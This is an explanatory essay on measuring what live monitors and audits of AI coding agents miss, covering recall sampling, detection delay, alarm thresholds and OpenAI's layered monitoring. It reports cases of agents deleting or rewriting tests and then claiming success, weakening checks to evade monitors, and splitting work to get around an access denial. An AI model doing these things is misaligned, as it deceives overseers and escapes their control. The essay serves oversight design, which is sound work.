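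People can also estimate an upper limit on how many bad runs the auditor missed by re-reading a random sample of the runs it cleared. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared runs are bad. Among 100,000 cleared runs, that could still mean nearly 1,000 bad ones. This limit assumes that the readers can recognise a bad run, which METR's investigators found difficult without a lot of context.

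Having several auditors read each run separately can reduce the number of bad runs missed. If two auditors each miss 20% of the bad runs and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of the bad runs. Flagging a run whenever either objects would raise the false alarm rate to nearly 10%. Requiring both to object would cut it to 0.25%, but the pair would then catch only 64% of the bad runs.

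These figures are too optimistic if both auditors misjudge the same cases, which is likely when they are copies of one model. In Mohammadi's tests, a majority vote over three readings brought no measurable improvement, and METR's second analyst had the same bias as its first. Using different models is better, provided that none is shown another's verdict. Their agreement still does not prove that a run was healthy, so people should re-read some of the runs that every auditor cleared.

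### Grading severity

The number of serious failures an audit finds also depends on how it defines "serious". *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a review of 8,600 real coding sessions by Transluce, a research organisation. The review looked for overselling success, such as presenting unfinished work as complete, and monitor evasion, which means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

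The team gave a Claude model a plain description and some annotated examples of each behaviour. The model drafted a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which people reviewed and rewrote where necessary. A judge model then used the rubric to record whether the behaviour was present, whether it was a close call, and whether it was severe. A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as damage that was hard to reverse or unreviewed code in a live product.

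| Severe cases | SWE-chat, a public collection | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The headline rate of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public collection; across both collections, the rate is about 1.1%. The very low rates in Transluce's own sessions suggest that the judge rarely labels a harmless session severe, at least in that kind of work, but they don't show how many severe cases it misses. The collections may also differ in their users, projects and models, so a company can't assume that either rate applies to its own agents.

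A company using a similar rubric would benefit from grading the model's conduct separately from its consequences. Under Transluce's definition, a blatant false claim that did no harm and a minor one that led to broken code in a live product can both count as severe. The first is mainly a reason to distrust the model, while the second is also a reason to add a check before release.

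## Using audits to measure what live monitoring misses

An auditor who reads a finished run can also judge whether the live monitor should have caught it. Over many runs, these verdicts measure how much the monitor misses, but only if the auditor also reads runs that the monitor didn't flag. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes current practice at frontier AI companies, where monitors flag suspicious transcripts and people review the flagged activity. The reviewers learn how many flags were correct, but not how many failures went unflagged.

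Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a company's 10,000 runs. Reviewers read all 500 and find 60 real failures, so precision is 12%. Recall, the share of all failures that the monitor caught, would be 86% if it had missed 10 failures and 23% if it had missed 200, but the flagged runs would look the same in both cases. If the company counted only the failures among flagged runs, it would calculate a recall of 100% for any monitor, even one that picked its 500 runs at random.

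### Sampling the runs that raised no alarm

Auditors can correct for this by also reading a random sample of the other 9,500 runs. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops this design for algorithms that search medical records. Reviewers check every record the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest, then weight each finding by the inverse of the record's chance of selection.

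With a 5% sample, the company reads 475 unflagged runs. If it finds two failures, each counts for 20, so it estimates that the monitor missed 40. The monitor flagged 60 failures, so its estimated recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Without the weights, the company would count only the 62 failures in the 975 runs it read and would report a recall of 60 out of 62, or 97%. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, leaving out the weights raised estimated recall by an average of 13 percentage points.

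Two findings are very little evidence. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 144 missed failures, which puts recall between 29% and 93%. The approximate formula that Tang and colleagues use gives recall between 28% and 85%, so even the choice of method matters with this few findings. The false alarm rate is much more certain, at about 4.4% whether the monitor missed 5 failures or 144, because healthy runs vastly outnumber failures either way.

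Tang and colleagues also tried the design on 2,503 breast cancer patients whose records clinicians had reviewed in full, so the algorithm's true recall was known. It had caught 63% of the cancers that returned within three years and missed 40. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients, which would contain about two of the missed cases on average. The resulting recall estimates were typically off by about 14 percentage points and averaged 65.5%, slightly too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on document searches, explains that recall estimates of this kind are biased because they depend on a ratio.

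The interval narrows more with the number of failures found than with the number of runs read. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about online platforms, where perhaps one post in 1,000 is a violation that moderation got wrong. Estimating a rare miss rate to within half its value requires finding about 15 failures. At the rate in the invoicing company's sample, reviewers would need to read roughly 3,600 unflagged runs to find that many.

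Auditing even 475 runs would take about 214 hours at 27 minutes a run, the time the Who&When experts needed. The company can spread the work over time. If four weeks of audits found eight failures in 1,900 sampled runs, estimated recall would still be 60%, with an interval of 43% to 78%. Pooling the weeks makes sense only if the agent, the monitor and the tasks have stayed much the same.

### Finding nothing

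If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. When a share *p* of runs are failures, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean runs, this gives the 1% limit used earlier to check an AI auditor.

For the invoicing company, if a sample of 475 runs contained no failures, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 0.63%, or about 60 among the 9,500. The monitor might then have caught only half of all failures. A company that reads 50 unflagged runs a month and finds no failures can rule out very little, because the rate could still be as high as 6%.

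Small samples also limit tests that start from known failures. The 17% miss rate of auto mode's classifier came from 52 actions, of which it missed nine. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, not for dangerous actions that nobody noticed and that therefore could not be among the 52.

### When the auditor is wrong

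The calculations so far assume that the auditor is always right. Suppose the auditor wrongly marks 1% of healthy runs as failures. The sample of 475 contains 473 healthy runs, so the audit would report about five false failures in addition to the two real ones. The company would then estimate 140 missed failures and a recall of 30%. The interval for recall would be about 17% to 52%, which excludes the true value of 60%.

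Missing real failures distorts the estimate less than false alarms do. An auditor that caught only 80% of real failures would find 1.6 in the sample on average instead of 2, and the estimate of recall would rise from 60% to about 65%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found the same asymmetry in AI labelling of rule-breaking content. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of the items it flags break no rule.

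The quickest remedy is to have a second reviewer check every finding. Re-reading seven runs takes about three hours and could remove most of the five false findings, if the second reviewer judges the runs independently. In the work on rule-breaking content, experts who checked the false findings judged most of them to be borderline rather than harmless. Reviewers of agent runs should therefore agree in advance on how to treat borderline cases, such as a deleted test that the agent mentions only in passing.

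Rechecking an auditor's findings can't reveal the failures it overlooked. To estimate how often the auditor misses failures, the company can plant known failures among the runs it audits. If the auditor catches 40 of 50, its catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. Planting known healthy runs is less useful for measuring false alarms. Even if the auditor cleared all 300 of them, by the rule of three it could still be wrongly flagging 1% of healthy runs, which is enough to ruin the estimate of what live monitoring missed. Checking the runs the auditor flagged is a better way to find false alarms.

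Experts can also judge a smaller set chosen with an AI auditor's help. Suppose the AI reads all 9,500 unflagged runs, catches 32 of the 40 missed failures and wrongly reports 1% of the healthy runs as failures. It would report about 127 runs. Experts could read all of these and a random sample of 348 of the runs it cleared, for a total of 475 readings, as before. They would confirm 32 missed failures, so the monitor's recall could be at most 65%. If they found no failures in the sample, by the rule of three there could still be about 80 more among the cleared runs, and recall could be as low as 35%.

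*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) studies a similar combination for disease registries, pairing an error-prone signal with a small random sample that experts judge perfectly. In its simulations, estimates that used both varied less than estimates from the random sample alone. However, the simplest intervals were too narrow when the sample was small, which is a reason to use exact or Bayesian intervals.

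An auditor that shares the monitor's blind spots is a more serious problem. If both classify a rewritten test as harmless, the audit won't count it as a miss, and the monitor will look more accurate than it is. As with a pair of AI auditors, people need to read some of the runs that both the monitor and the auditor cleared.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

A random audit can sample some runs at a higher rate than others. Most monitors give each run a score, and missed failures may cluster just below the alarm threshold. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores contain 30 of the 40 missed failures, and the other 8,500 contain 10. An even sample of 475 runs estimates the total number of missed failures with a typical error of about 28. Randomly sampling 175 of the high-scoring runs and 300 of the others instead reduces that error to about 20.

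This split comes from Neyman allocation, which gives each group a share of the reading in proportion to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its failure rate. The estimate stays unbiased because the weights change to match the split. Each failure found among the high-scoring runs now counts as 1,000/175, or about 5.7, failures, and each one found among the others counts as 8,500/300, or about 28.

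Every run needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the company read only the high-scoring runs, it would learn nothing about the failures that the monitor scores as normal, which are the ones it most needs to know about. Reviewers must also read the runs that the computer draws, even if others look more interesting. Tang and colleagues tested a case where records with the outcome were slightly more likely to be selected than the design assumed. The recall estimates became biased and their intervals less reliable.

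The example is favourable because real scores may be a poor guide to where the misses are. In the cancer data, even the best possible split would have reduced the typical error by only 4% to 10%. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest reading a random pilot sample first and changing the split only if the pilot results indicate a worthwhile gain. Their own pilots didn't consistently improve the cancer estimates, partly because a pilot of 75 records contains very few missed cases. I would start with an even sample and use the more complicated design only for a company that already has a record of its monitor's misses.

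### Dating failures to measure delay

The monitor's log shows when an alarm went off, but computing the detection delay also requires the onset, which an audit has to supply.

This calculation should also include the misses estimated from the audit sample. If the alarm came within ten steps of onset in 45 of the 60 caught failures, that is 75% of caught failures but 45% of all failures, counting the estimated 40 misses. Because the number of misses is uncertain, the share of all failures could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%.

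Errors in dating the onset of failures spread out the measured delays, even when the errors average to zero. Suppose every alarm comes six steps after onset, but the auditor dates a third of the onsets three steps too early and another third three steps too late. The measured delays are then nine steps for the first third, three for the second and six for the rest. The average is still six, but a third of the failures appear to have been caught within five steps, when none were.

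Errors in dating onsets also distort the average delay if they all go in the same direction. An auditor who dates each failure from its first symptom would put the onset in the invoicing run at step 24 instead of step 21, halving the measured delay from six steps to three. Knowing when the alarm went off can bias the date too, so the auditor should record an onset before seeing the alarm.

Late dating can even put the onset after the alarm. If the auditor chose step 28, one step after the alarm, the delay would be minus one step. The company should keep such delays in the average, rather than discard them as impossible or call the alarms false, unless a closer look shows that the alarm really did come before the trouble. Discarding only the negative delays removes errors in one direction and makes the average too long.

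The company can roughly measure the error in auditors' dates by having two auditors separately date the failures in the same runs. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the difference between their dates is twice the variance of one auditor's error. A typical difference of seven steps then means a typical error of about five. The company can subtract the variance of one auditor's error from the variance of the measured delays to estimate how much the real delays vary. If both auditors date failures from the first symptom, they will agree closely and still be wrong, so the company should check some dates with restart experiments like those of Shen and colleagues.

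### Runs that nobody monitored

A failure can also go unnoticed because no monitor was running. In November 2026, Apollo Research proposed six claims about monitoring that outside evaluators could test while working inside an AI developer (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). The first claim, coverage, is that monitors are in place wherever the developer uses its models internally. The second, capability, is that the monitors would detect an agent that went rogue.

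A random sample measures how much live monitoring misses only if the company draws it from a complete list of runs. Monitoring logs leave out unmonitored runs, so a sample drawn from them can't include those runs. The list should come from another source, such as records of computer use or billing.

Suppose the company finds another 2,000 runs that never reached the monitor. If 1% of them failed, the same rate as in the monitored runs, there are 20 more missed failures and overall recall falls from 60% to 50%. If 3% failed, recall falls to 37.5%. The higher rate is plausible, since unmonitored runs are often in new or unusual settings. A more accurate monitor would catch none of these failures. The company has to connect the monitor to the missing runs, which may be much easier than making the monitor more accurate.

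The Hugging Face incident was partly a coverage failure, because OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on the evaluations where it began. Coverage figures also depend heavily on which runs are supposed to be monitored. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor didn't cover less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic, but Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, later estimated that around 10% of eligible internal Codex traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

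Apollo's third claim is that the monitors can be trusted. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Even a capable monitor that ran on every session could fail to report misconduct by a model like itself, so testing this claim requires auditors who are people or different models.

### Replays, synthetic cases and live traffic

Sampling live traffic is the only direct way to estimate how many failures a monitor misses in actual use, but a company that changes its monitor every month can't wait for 15 missed failures to turn up. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks alongside audits of current internal traffic. The discussion of dividing review returns to OpenAI's sampling of unflagged activity.

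Replaying a past incident through a new monitor takes minutes and tests it on a real failure, but somebody must have noticed that failure the first time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour the company had found, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around limits on access to data. A developer could turn cases like these into good replay tests, but couldn't use them to estimate the monitor's miss rate in ordinary use, because they exclude failures nobody noticed. Developers also tend to improve a monitor until it catches the incidents they know about, so a perfect score on those incidents is weak evidence that it will catch others.

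The company can create as many synthetic cases as it likes, and it knows their onsets. With 400 synthetic failures, a measured miss rate of 17% would have an interval of about 14% to 21%, far narrower than the one from 52 actions. Synthetic cases are therefore well suited to comparing two versions of a monitor. But the interval applies only to failures like the synthetic ones, which may be easier to catch than natural failures. The agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this awareness as an issue for its fixed tests, and Zhang chose real coding sessions partly to avoid it.

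Live traffic also contains failures that nobody thought to test for, which replays and synthetic cases can't supply. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI says that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. Failures found in live traffic can be turned into replay tests in this way.

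User reactions can also reveal some of these failures. OpenAI has described using reasoning models to read these reactions for subtle signs that a model had failed users, even when the users hadn't realised it themselves. These signs can give another estimate of how many failures the monitor misses. If they identify 20 failures and the monitor caught 12 of them, its recall is about 60%. This assumes that users are as likely to react to a failure the monitor missed as to one it caught. Obvious failures probably attract both a reaction and an alarm, which would make the recall estimate too high. The random sample doesn't depend on this assumption, so it should remain the main estimate, and user reactions can be used to find more cases.

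## Dividing review between live checks and later audits

Time spent reading unflagged runs leaves reviewers less time to answer live alarms. A company with a fixed number of reviewers therefore has to decide which failures to look for live and which to leave to an audit. The choice depends mostly on how the harm occurs and how long it stays reversible.

### A procedure based on how harm arrives

For each kind of action that an agent can take, a company could go through these steps in order:

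1. If a single action could do serious harm, look for a way to make it reversible, such as holding emails in an outbox or keeping deleted files for 48 hours.
2. If that isn't possible, put a blocking check before the action.
3. If the harm builds up over several steps and the trajectory shows signs of it early enough to act, use a live alarm.
4. If the harm shows only in the outcome, or only when someone compares many runs, leave it to an audit.

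If an action can be undone only for a limited time, reviewers need to check it within that time. A 48-hour undo window is no help if the company reviews its runs once a month.

The agent in the invoicing run never contacted customers, but suppose that at step 22, just after its bad edit, it had proposed emailing corrected invoices to 300 of them. No test had failed yet, so a blocking check would have had to block the emails by default or ask a person. An outbox that held the emails for a few steps, which is a form of fixed-lag smoothing, would have worked better because the alarm at step 27 would have come in time to cancel them.

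The live alarm was the right kind of review for the edit at step 21. Nothing about the edit would have triggered a blocking check, and version control could undo it. The damage grew over the following steps, test results showed evidence of it from step 24, and the alarm came early enough to save 13 steps.

The procedure is harder to apply to the rewritten tests at step 34. A fixed rule can flag the change immediately, but agents also edit tests for good reasons. To find out that this agent was hiding a failure, someone has to compare the new tests with the originals or wait for the acceptance tests. The company should therefore flag the edit live and judge it afterwards. Only an audit of many runs can show how often its agents hide failures this way.

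### A threshold based on costs

A live alarm needs a threshold, and the company can choose one by comparing the harm from late alarms with the cost of false ones. Suppose each step between onset and alarm does harm *c*, each false alarm costs *a*, and a healthy run goes wrong with chance ρ at each step. The delay law puts the average delay at about log γ / *D*, where γ is the average run length to false alarm and *D* is the information per step. The average loss per step is then about:

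ρ*c*(log γ)/*D* + *a*/γ

Raising γ increases the first term and reduces the second. The slope of the total is ρ*c*/(*D*γ) − *a*/γ², which is zero at the lowest loss:

γ = *aD*/(ρ*c*)

The company could measure both false alarms and detection delays in minutes of staff time. Suppose a false alarm takes 5 minutes to dismiss, and each step of undetected failure adds 2 minutes of repair work. If ρ is 0.0005, so that about 2% of 40-step runs go wrong, and *D* is still 0.5, the best γ is 2,500, which gives a delay of about 16 steps.

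If the repair work takes ten times as long, the best γ falls to 250, but the delay falls only to about 11 steps. Siegmund's more accurate formula gives a drop from 12 steps to 8, nearly the same saving. The lower γ also raises the share of healthy 40-step runs that set off an alarm from 1.6% to about 15%.

At the best threshold, the loss from delay is log γ times the loss from false alarms, or nearly eight times as large when γ is 2,500. Most of the loss therefore comes from delay, which the threshold can change only a little. For the case with tenfold harm, the formula gives:

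| What the company does | γ | Delay in steps | Minutes lost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old threshold | 2,500 | 16 | 158 |
| Lowers the threshold | 250 | 11 | 130 |
| Doubles *D* and resets the threshold | 500 | 6 | 72 |
| Cuts the cost of a false alarm to a tenth and resets the threshold | 25 | 6 | 84 |

Doubling *D* saves about three times as much as lowering the threshold alone. Making false alarms less disruptive also helps a lot, although the delay law is only a rough guide at a γ as low as 25. Auto mode and Auto-review can be fairly strict partly because they let a blocked agent try something else, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

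A blocking check can save more repair time than a lower threshold when the first bad action is recognisable. With the old threshold, each failure takes about 313 minutes to repair. Lowering the threshold saves 92 of those minutes, while a check that stopped half of the failures at their first bad action would save an average of 156. The formula also leads to blocking checks when the harm is large enough. If each step of delay added 5,000 minutes of repair work, the best γ would be 1, meaning an alarm at every step, which amounts to requiring approval for every action.

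The company will rarely know ρ or *c* well, and setting γ too low raises the loss more than setting it too high. In the original example, where the best γ is 2,500, a value ten times too low raises the loss by about 76%, compared with 16% for a value ten times too high. When in doubt, a company with long runs should choose the higher threshold.

That advice doesn't carry over to short runs, because the formula is for runs that never end. In a short run, a higher threshold may mean no alarm before the run ends. If a failing run has only three steps left, as was common in the outside collection that Dubey examined, even a low threshold rarely gives an alarm in time, so the false alarms it causes bring little benefit.

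The formula also assumes that an alarm ends the harm, but Dubey's best repair method rescued only 45% of the runs that had gone wrong. Like the criteria behind CUSUM, the formula treats every step of delay as equally harmful. The harm from a false alarm isn't constant either, since people who see many of them may start to dismiss real ones. A company that one deleted database could ruin should remove the agent's permission to delete it rather than try to minimise average loss.

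### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI has moved from reviewing finished sessions towards checking them while they run. In March 2026, its monitoring of internal coding agents was a fast retrospective audit, with each session reviewed within 30 minutes of its completion. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and severe cases went on to people.

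By August OpenAI had added live checks. SecurityWeek describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every sampled token, and automated investigators that study its reasoning and tool use when something looks wrong. Serious alerts page the security and research teams. If they can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, the agent is stopped.

In October, OpenAI described four automated monitoring layers, followed by human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. Monitoring is only one part of its defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also covers sandboxes that contain models during research and safeguards that block actions.

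Layered review saves effort because each layer checks only what the previous one flagged. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 sessions are real failures. Each layer flags 10% of the healthy sessions it checks. The probes and the reviewer each flag 90% of the failures they check, and the investigating agent flags 95%.

| Stage | Sessions read | Failures passed on | Healthy sessions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
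| Activation probes | 10,000 | 90 | 990 |
| Model reviewer | 1,080 | 81 | 99 |
| Investigating agent | 180 | 77 | 10 |
| People | 87 | | |

People read only 87 sessions, and nearly nine in ten of them are real failures. However, the layers together miss 23 failures, more than twice as many as the probes alone miss. If the reviewer read all 10,000 sessions instead of only those the probes flagged, the system would catch about 86 failures instead of 77. The reviewer would have to read roughly 1,000 more sessions for each extra failure caught.

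The example assumes that the stages make independent mistakes. If they tend to make mistakes on the same sessions, together they miss fewer than 23 failures, because the reviewer would have missed many of the failures that the probes let through anyway. But the company would also find it harder to discover those misses by having the reviewer check the probes' work.

Each layer also adds delay. Suppose the reviewer takes one minute, the investigating agent ten, and people up to 30. An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds would complete two steps during the review, 20 during the investigation, and up to 60 while people decide. The company can prevent these steps by pausing the agent at an early layer, but it then pauses more healthy sessions. Pausing when the probes raise a flag would stop 990 healthy sessions, most for only a minute, while pausing only after the reviewer confirms the flag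 would stop 99, most for about ten minutes.

At that speed, the invoicing run would take 20 minutes, and the alarm at step 27 would come after about 13. If people then took 30 minutes to respond, they would act only about six minutes sooner than people who received a report half an hour after the run ended. For a run this short, live monitoring helps very little unless a program can pause the agent automatically. The same 30-minute response would have been far more useful in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, where the runs lasted many hours.

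This monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's use of compute, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly on to customers.

The layers of review do not reveal how much they miss. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic, even though the monitor had a perfect score on a test with sabotaged code.

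In the example with 10,000 sessions, a random sample of what the probes passed would measure their misses directly. A 5% sample of the 8,920 sessions they passed would be 446 sessions, which would add about 41% to the reviewer's workload. The sample would contain a missed failure only about once in every two batches of 10,000, so a company handling one batch a week would need more than half a year to find 15 missed failures. The sample is useful for estimating recall, but it catches too few failures to be much of a safeguard. It also measures only the probes, so the company would need separate samples of what the reviewer and the investigating agent had cleared.

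### What developers do

Developers who supervise their own agents seem to prefer later audits to live checks. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched an agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unless something prompted them to, and those who did look mostly skimmed it. The interviewees talked far more about reviewing the result afterwards. All 17 used coding agents regularly, 12 of them daily, so inexperience is unlikely to explain this.

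The researchers suggest that developers check an agent's work only at the end because of how they assign it. Developers split large tasks into small ones, which an agent finishes quickly and which are easy to check afterward, so they gain little from watching. The interviews did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the habit becomes riskier as people give agents longer tasks. Many agents now work for hours, and a developer who checks only at the end may find hours of work built on an early mistake.

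The developers also learned little they could use from watching live. They noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. When they stepped in, they often failed to correct the agent. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't recover, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This limits the value of an early alarm, although stopping a run that would fail still saves time and may prevent damage.

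The later reviews were also difficult because developers found the agents' code harder to understand than their own and felt they had to review everything again after each correction. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. To save effort, some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This would have failed on the invoicing run, where the tests passed because the agent had rewritten them. A quick audit should therefore at least check that the tests haven't been changed.

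### The case for detecting failures live

Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose report has contributors from companies, universities and civil society, argues for much more live detection than these developers practised. It reasons that agents act directly on the world, so a failure can cause an incident before anyone reviews the output. How much detection an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and its affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed procedure. The group also points to safety-critical industries, where failure detection has reduced harm.

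This is convincing for high-stakes actions, but when the harm is immediate and irreversible, detection has to come before the action. Partnership on AI calls for controls before the action, as well as during and across steps. Its framework also treats actions through outside services as only conditionally reversible. This matches what happened at PocketOS, where recovery depended on which of the provider's routes the agent had used.

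The argument for monitoring every run is less convincing. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Auditing one run in a hundred can still produce an estimate of how often agents fail, but live monitoring protects only the runs it covers. OpenAI's extra 20% is well below the cost of running a second agent, but a small company that pays for a large judge model at every step could easily spend more.

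Live monitoring can also interrupt the agent's work. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor for its long-running model deliberately cautious, then tuned it to interrupt less. Evidence early in a run is also weak. The early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested could barely tell failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. Higher stakes don't make failures easier to detect, so when the stakes are high and the early signs are weak, an alarm may give false reassurance, and limiting what the agent can do is safer.

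Auditing a complete record after the run can also be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $300 in API credits per transcript. Hall and Thompson note that the investigators repeatedly had to ask for more capacity, until their limit had grown tenfold. Few companies would audit ordinary runs that closely, so most audits need to choose a small number of runs carefully.

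### Turning audit findings into live checks

An audit can find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to monitor. The company can then write a live check for them, and the next audit can measure what that check misses.

OpenAI followed this pattern with its long-running model. Before restoring access, it tested its new whole-trajectory monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated every action they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. A reviewer who judged the command without knowing the outcome might have called it serious.

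The replays were a limited test. OpenAI used only a small number of situations, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

Sometimes the best response to a finding is to remove its cause. IT Brief Australia describes another OpenAI agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting up its work so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop, so the company still needed to monitor for them.

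The invoicing company might begin with an audit that finds several runs in which the agent rewrote tests. The company adds a rule that flags any edit to a test file. The next audit finds an agent that left the test files alone but changed a setting so that the failing tests no longer ran. The company extends the rule to cover the settings, and the audit after that measures what the rule still misses.

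An audit finding should become a live check only if the failure leaves a clear sign in the prefix, early enough for someone to act. Otherwise the company should keep looking for that failure in audits, because each new live check adds false alarms. Twenty independent checks that each flag 0.5% of healthy runs would together flag nearly 10%. The company should also drop old checks that no longer find anything, after confirming with planted failures that they still work.

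Auditors can look for failures before they happen in ordinary use. OpenAI combines monitoring during training and deployment with simulated deployments and adversarial audits, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. These can reveal a new kind of failure sooner, but not how common it is.

### A weekly budget for 10,000 runs

Suppose the company has three full-time reviewers, or 120 hours a week, for 10,000 weekly runs of 40 steps each. About 2% of the runs, or 200 a week, fail. The company sets γ at 2,500, and the live alarm catches half of the failures.

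The company also has a blocking check. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the agent stopped to ask the user after three of 10,000 actions. At that rate, the company's 400,000 weekly actions would produce about 120 questions. The time per audited run is 27 minutes, which is how long the Who&When experts needed, and the other times are guesses.

| Work | Cases per week | Minutes each | Hours |
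|---|---|---|---|
| Questions after a blocked action | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| False live alarms | 156 | 5 | 13 |
| Real live alarms | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Random audit of runs without an alarm | 100 | 27 | 45 |
| Targeted audit, such as runs that edited tests | 20 | 27 | 9 |
| Second readings and writing new checks | | | 18 |
| **Total** | | | **120** |

The live checks take 48 hours, and the rest of the review time goes to audits and follow-up work. The random audit, which is meant to estimate recall and find new kinds of failure, takes the largest share. It finds only about one missed failure a week, compared with the 100 that the alarm catches. At that rate, the reviewers would need about 15 weeks to find 15, enough for a rough estimate of how many failures the alarm misses.

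The company could try to catch failures sooner by lowering γ to 250. This would shorten the delay by about five steps, but false alarms would rise from 156 to about 1,450 a week, and dismissing them would take about 121 hours, which would use up the entire budget. If the harm per step were ten times as large, the cost formula would give this threshold, because it counts each false alarm as five minutes however many there are. With a fixed staff, each false alarm also takes time from real alarms and audits, so the company should use a higher value for *a*.

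Having an AI auditor read all the runs that raised no alarm wouldn't solve the staffing problem. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy runs, people would need around 217 hours to read those alone. The reviewers could instead use the AI's scores to choose the 20 runs for the targeted audit, and keep the random sample to measure what both the alarm and the AI miss.

The split should change with circumstances. When the company installs a new model, it knows little about how the agent fails, and the alarm may be badly calibrated. For the first few weeks, the company could move the 18 hours for writing checks to the random audit, which would allow another 40 readings a week. Before the agent first runs with permission to pay suppliers or delete customer records, the company should add a way to undo these actions or a check that can block them, whatever the audits have found so far.
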